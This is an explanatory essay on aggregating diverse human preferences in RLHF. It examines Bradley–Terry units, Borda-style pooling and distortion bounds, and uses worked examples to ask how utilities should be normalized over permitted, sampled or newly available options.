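Developers of AI systems usually have to infer what people want from their choices, whereas a town can ask its residents how they feel about each building. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these picks to fit a reward function, which gives every response a number, and then train the model to produce responses with high rewards. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on RLHF, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this process treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. If people really want different things, the single reward function is a compromise between them, whether or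 not the developers intended it.

### What comparisons say about units

The usual statistical model of such choices is called Bradley–Terry. A person with utilities *u* picks *x* over *y* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))),

where *β* measures how reliably the person's choices follow their utilities. If the two utilities are equal, the choice is a coin toss.

This does not solve the problem of units, because choices reveal only the product of *β* and the difference in utility. Suppose Ann picks one response over another 73% of the time, and Ben picks the other one 88% of the time. If *β* is 1 for both, Ann's utilities differ by 1 and Ben's by 2, so Ben seems to care twice as much. But he may just read more carefully, and if his *β* is 2, his utilities also differ by 1. Anyone who gives everybody the same *β* is therefore treating consistent choices as a sign of strong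 preferences.

Learning from people's behavior instead of their comparisons has the same problem. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia note in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that a person's reward function can't be distinguished from the same function doubled by observing behavior, so an AI system can't tell which of the two to add to other people's.

Pooling everyone's answers makes things worse, because it hides even the relative strength of each person's preferences. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and *β* is 5 for everyone. A third of the people prefer response *x* by 1, and the rest prefer *y* by 0.22. Each response then wins about half of the comparisons, although *x* has the higher average utility by 0.19. If we swap the names of the responses, the data look the same, but *y* is now better. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem remains even with unlimited data, unless the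 chance of picking a response rises linearly with its utility advantage. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences, but not to show whether someone who answers consistently cares more or is just more careful.

Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward function to pooled comparisons, with no limits on the function's form, ranks responses by Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much value users can lose this way. In its example, with 0.9 in place of the paper's 1 − *ε*, half the users value *A*, *B* and *C* at 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other half value them at 0, 1 and 0.9. If everyone always picks the response they like better, every comparison splits evenly,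 so all three responses get the same reward. A system that picks among them at random gives users an average value of 0.63, while always choosing *C* would give them 0.9.

### What published methods do

Several papers assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make this assumption in *Distortion of AI Alignment* and point out that it is weaker than requiring each person's utilities to span the whole range from 0 to 1. Halpern and colleagues call such rewards "normalized", but the assumption limits each person's influence without equalizing it.

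Gölz and colleagues use the assumption to limit distortion, the worst-case ratio used to judge voting rules. They study Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, and prove that it has the lowest possible distortion when each person makes one comparison. At *β* = 5 the ratio is about 2.5, so the method guarantees roughly 40% of the best average utility. RLHF can do far worse, especially when training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

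The proof gives everyone the same *β*. If a person's utilities span a range of 0.2 and we stretch them to fill the zero-one scale, we have to divide that person's *β* by 5 to predict the same choices. The theorem therefore applies to zero-one utilities, and so to relative utilitarianism, only if everyone picks their best response over their worst equally reliably.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) keep both assumptions but let the system respond differently to different groups of users. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. Serving people separately avoids much of the conflict between them, so how their units compare matters less. But separate responses aren't possible when people must share one outcome, such as a single budget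 that an assistant manages for two people.

Zhong and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each person and then combine them in several ways. Their Nash solution subtracts the reward of each person's worst available action but doesn't divide by a range, because it multiplies people's gains and a product doesn't need a common unit. Their utilitarian version adds up the learned rewards without scaling them. The model puts the same upper limit on everyone's parameters, but this doesn't give people equal reward ranges.

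Only Alamdari and colleagues write down the zero-one formula. They apply it to policies, which are plans for what the system will do in every situation. But the rules they recommend use ranks, such as the fraction of all policies that a person likes less than the chosen one, instead of adding up the scaled utilities. For these rules, the scaling is only a convenience.

They tested the rules in a simulation where a system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and each simulated person cared about one warehouse. The researchers multiplied people's penalties for incidents by random factors, which made some people's penalties much larger than others'. Adding up raw rewards almost ignored one of the five people, while the rank-based rules treated them nearly equally. This is good evidence against adding raw rewards, but it is little evidence about relative utilitarianism, because the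 researchers didn't test the sum of scaled rewards.

That sum would have a computational advantage. Finding a person's best and worst policies requires solving two ordinary planning problems, and maximizing the scaled sum requires one more. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some of the voting rules they consider are computationally hard. The rank-based rules also depend on how many policies there are of each kind, so giving the system a second way to do the same thing can change their result, while the ends of each person's zero-one scale stay the same.

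### Should forbidden options count?

"All policies" could include policies that the system's rules forbid. Suppose Ann and Ben share an AI assistant that has time for one more job today. It could do *p*, which Ann wants, *r*, which Ben wants, or *q*, a compromise. It could also publish Ben's medical records (*s*), which its rules forbid. Ben would hate this, and Ann wouldn't care.

| | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* (forbidden) |
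|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, raw | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, raw | 0 | 8 | 10 | −90 |
| Ann, scaled with or without *s* | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, scaled without *s* | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | |
| Sum without *s* | 1 | **1.2** | 1 | |
| Ben, scaled with *s* | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with *s* | **1.9** | 1.38 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant picks *q* if only permitted options set the scale. Including *s* makes it pick *p*, the worst permitted option for Ben, because his range becomes ten times as long and his preference for *r* over *p* counts for 0.1 instead of 1. The rule against *s* exists to protect Ben, but he loses the compromise *q* because *s* would be so bad for him. Any forbidden option that Ben values below about −3.3, not just one at −90, has the same effect if Ann finds it no worse than *r*.

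Impossible options can show how much is at stake, as they did for the kindergarten children, and this may be a reason to count *s*. Ben hardly minds which job the assistant does, compared with having his medical records published. But suppose the rules also forbid an option *t*, which is worth −90 to Ann and 0 to Ben. If *s* and *t* both count, the sums for *p*, *q* and *r* are 1.9, 1.92 and 1.9, so *q* wins again. The choice between three harmless jobs then depends on whether the developers' list of prohibitions includes something Ann dreads. The winning margin has also shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02, which is probably smaller than the errors in any reward function learned from comparisons.

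Forbidden options can also distort the scale by setting its top. If Ben would love to read Ann's email, counting that option would reduce his influence over everything else, even though the assistant will never let him do it. This is the nightclub problem from bargaining, and leaving out forbidden options solves it in the same way.

Scaling over permitted options is close to what Peitler and Schlag call scaling by the menu. Their theorem is about a planner who already knows everyone's preferences. None of the AI papers above tests what happens when forbidden options are left out, so the case for leaving them out rests on examples like this one.

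### Scaling over sampled responses

A language model could write any text, so it has too many options to list. Developers can only sample some responses and scale users' preferences over those. If the sample contains just *p* and *q*, the two options tie with a total score of 1 each. The compromise, *r*, wins only if it is in the sample too.

Samples also tend to contain many versions of the same answer. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of *r* that both Ann and Ben like very slightly less than the original. Under the Borda count, *p*, *q* and *r* were tied with 2 points each, but now *r* leads with 4 points to 3 each for *p* and *q*. The zero-one totals hardly change. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix for Bradley–Terry rewards that gives less weight to responses with close neighbors, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

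Freak responses are a bigger problem for zero-one scaling, because a single sampled response that Ben detests affects him just as *s* did. Larger samples don't necessarily help, since they are more likely to include a terrible response. Developers who scale this way should at least remove responses that break the rules before calculating anyone's range.

Training methods more often use the standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to a request, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides by their standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favors the most common preferences. They sort users into groups with similar tastes and scale each response's reward using the average and standard deviation of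 all past rewards for that group. When a language model had to predict which of four films a user would watch next, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%. The test concerned personal recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the same scaling would produce fair decisions for a group.

Scaling by samples can also change people's weights during training. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves this for a system with several objectives. If we divide each objective by its spread in the current sample before combining them, its actual weight becomes proportional to its intended weight divided by that spread. With spreads of 1 and 4, two objectives that should count equally get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and these change whenever the system's behavior does. Combining the objectives first and then scaling the total keeps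 the intended weights.

Dividing by the spread changes the objectives' weights, which is a mistake in that paper because its objectives already share a common scale. People's utilities have no common scale, so changing their weights is the purpose of the division. But weights that depend on what the system is currently doing are hard to justify. If training makes every sampled response nearly perfect for Ann, her spread becomes tiny, and the trivial differences that remain count as much as differences that matter a great deal to Ben.

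### An agent that rescales at every step

An AI agent making many choices during a long task could scale everyone's utilities over the actions available at each choice. This treats every decision as equally important to everybody. Suppose the agent can help either Ann or Ben on Monday, and again on Tuesday. Getting help is worth 9 to Ann on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and the reverse for Ben. If we scale each day separately, helping Ann and helping Ben tie on both days. If we instead scale over plans for both days, helping Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday scores 1.8 out of a possible 2, while tossing a coin each day scores 1 on average.

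Rescaling can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara ask the assistant to book a holiday. It can book a cabin today, or wait until tomorrow and book either a hotel or a campsite. Their scaled utilities today are these:

| | Cabin | Hotel | Campsite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | **1.9** | 1.1 |

The hotel has the highest total, so the assistant lets the cabin go and waits. The next day only two options remain, so zero-one scaling is equivalent to majority voting. Ben and Cara both prefer the campsite, which wins by 2 to 1. The assistant books the campsite, which it ranked last the day before, although nobody has changed their mind and nothing unexpected has happened.

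An agent that foresaw this would book the cabin today, because waiting would lead to the campsite. The cabin gives a total of 1.5, which is more than the campsite's 1.1 but less than the 1.9 the agent could have had by keeping today's scale and booking the hotel tomorrow. For the same reason, a government that rescales preferences to fit the available options can cycle between choices.

Scaling over whole policies, as Alamdari and colleagues do, prevents this if the agent does it once, at the start. The agent then chooses between booking the cabin, waiting and booking the hotel, and waiting and booking the campsite, and it can carry out the best policy to the end. If it recalculates the ranges tomorrow using only the policies still possible, the problem comes back. This follows from the arithmetic, and none of these papers reports an agent that behaved this way.

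### When new options appear

A fixed set of options also has a drawback, because the agent may discover options outside it. Suppose Ann's and Ben's scales run over *p*, *q* and *r*, and the assistant then gets a new tool that makes possible an option *n*, worth 30 to Ann and −10 to Ben. On the old scale, Ann's score for *n* is 3 and Ben's is −1. The total is 2, so *n* beats the compromise *q*, whose total is still 1.2. One person's strong preference can now outweigh everyone else's whole range, which the zero-one scale was supposed to prevent.

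If the assistant includes *n* in the scale, *q* still leads with 1.03, while *n* and *r* each score 1. But adding *n* changes how the old options compare, because Ann's preferences among them now count for a third as much as before and Ben's for half as much. As a result, *r* beats *p*, which it used to tie. If the assistant had promised to alternate between jobs *p* and *r*, it would now have a reason to break that promise.

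A reasonable compromise is to keep the scale fixed during a task and update it between tasks, using every policy that the rules permit and the system could carry out. A new tool would then affect people's influence only from the next task on. People could still disagree about which policies to include, and could try to gain influence by misreporting their preferences or adding options. Someone with far more at stake than other users would still need separate protection, such as a rule that forbids serious harm.
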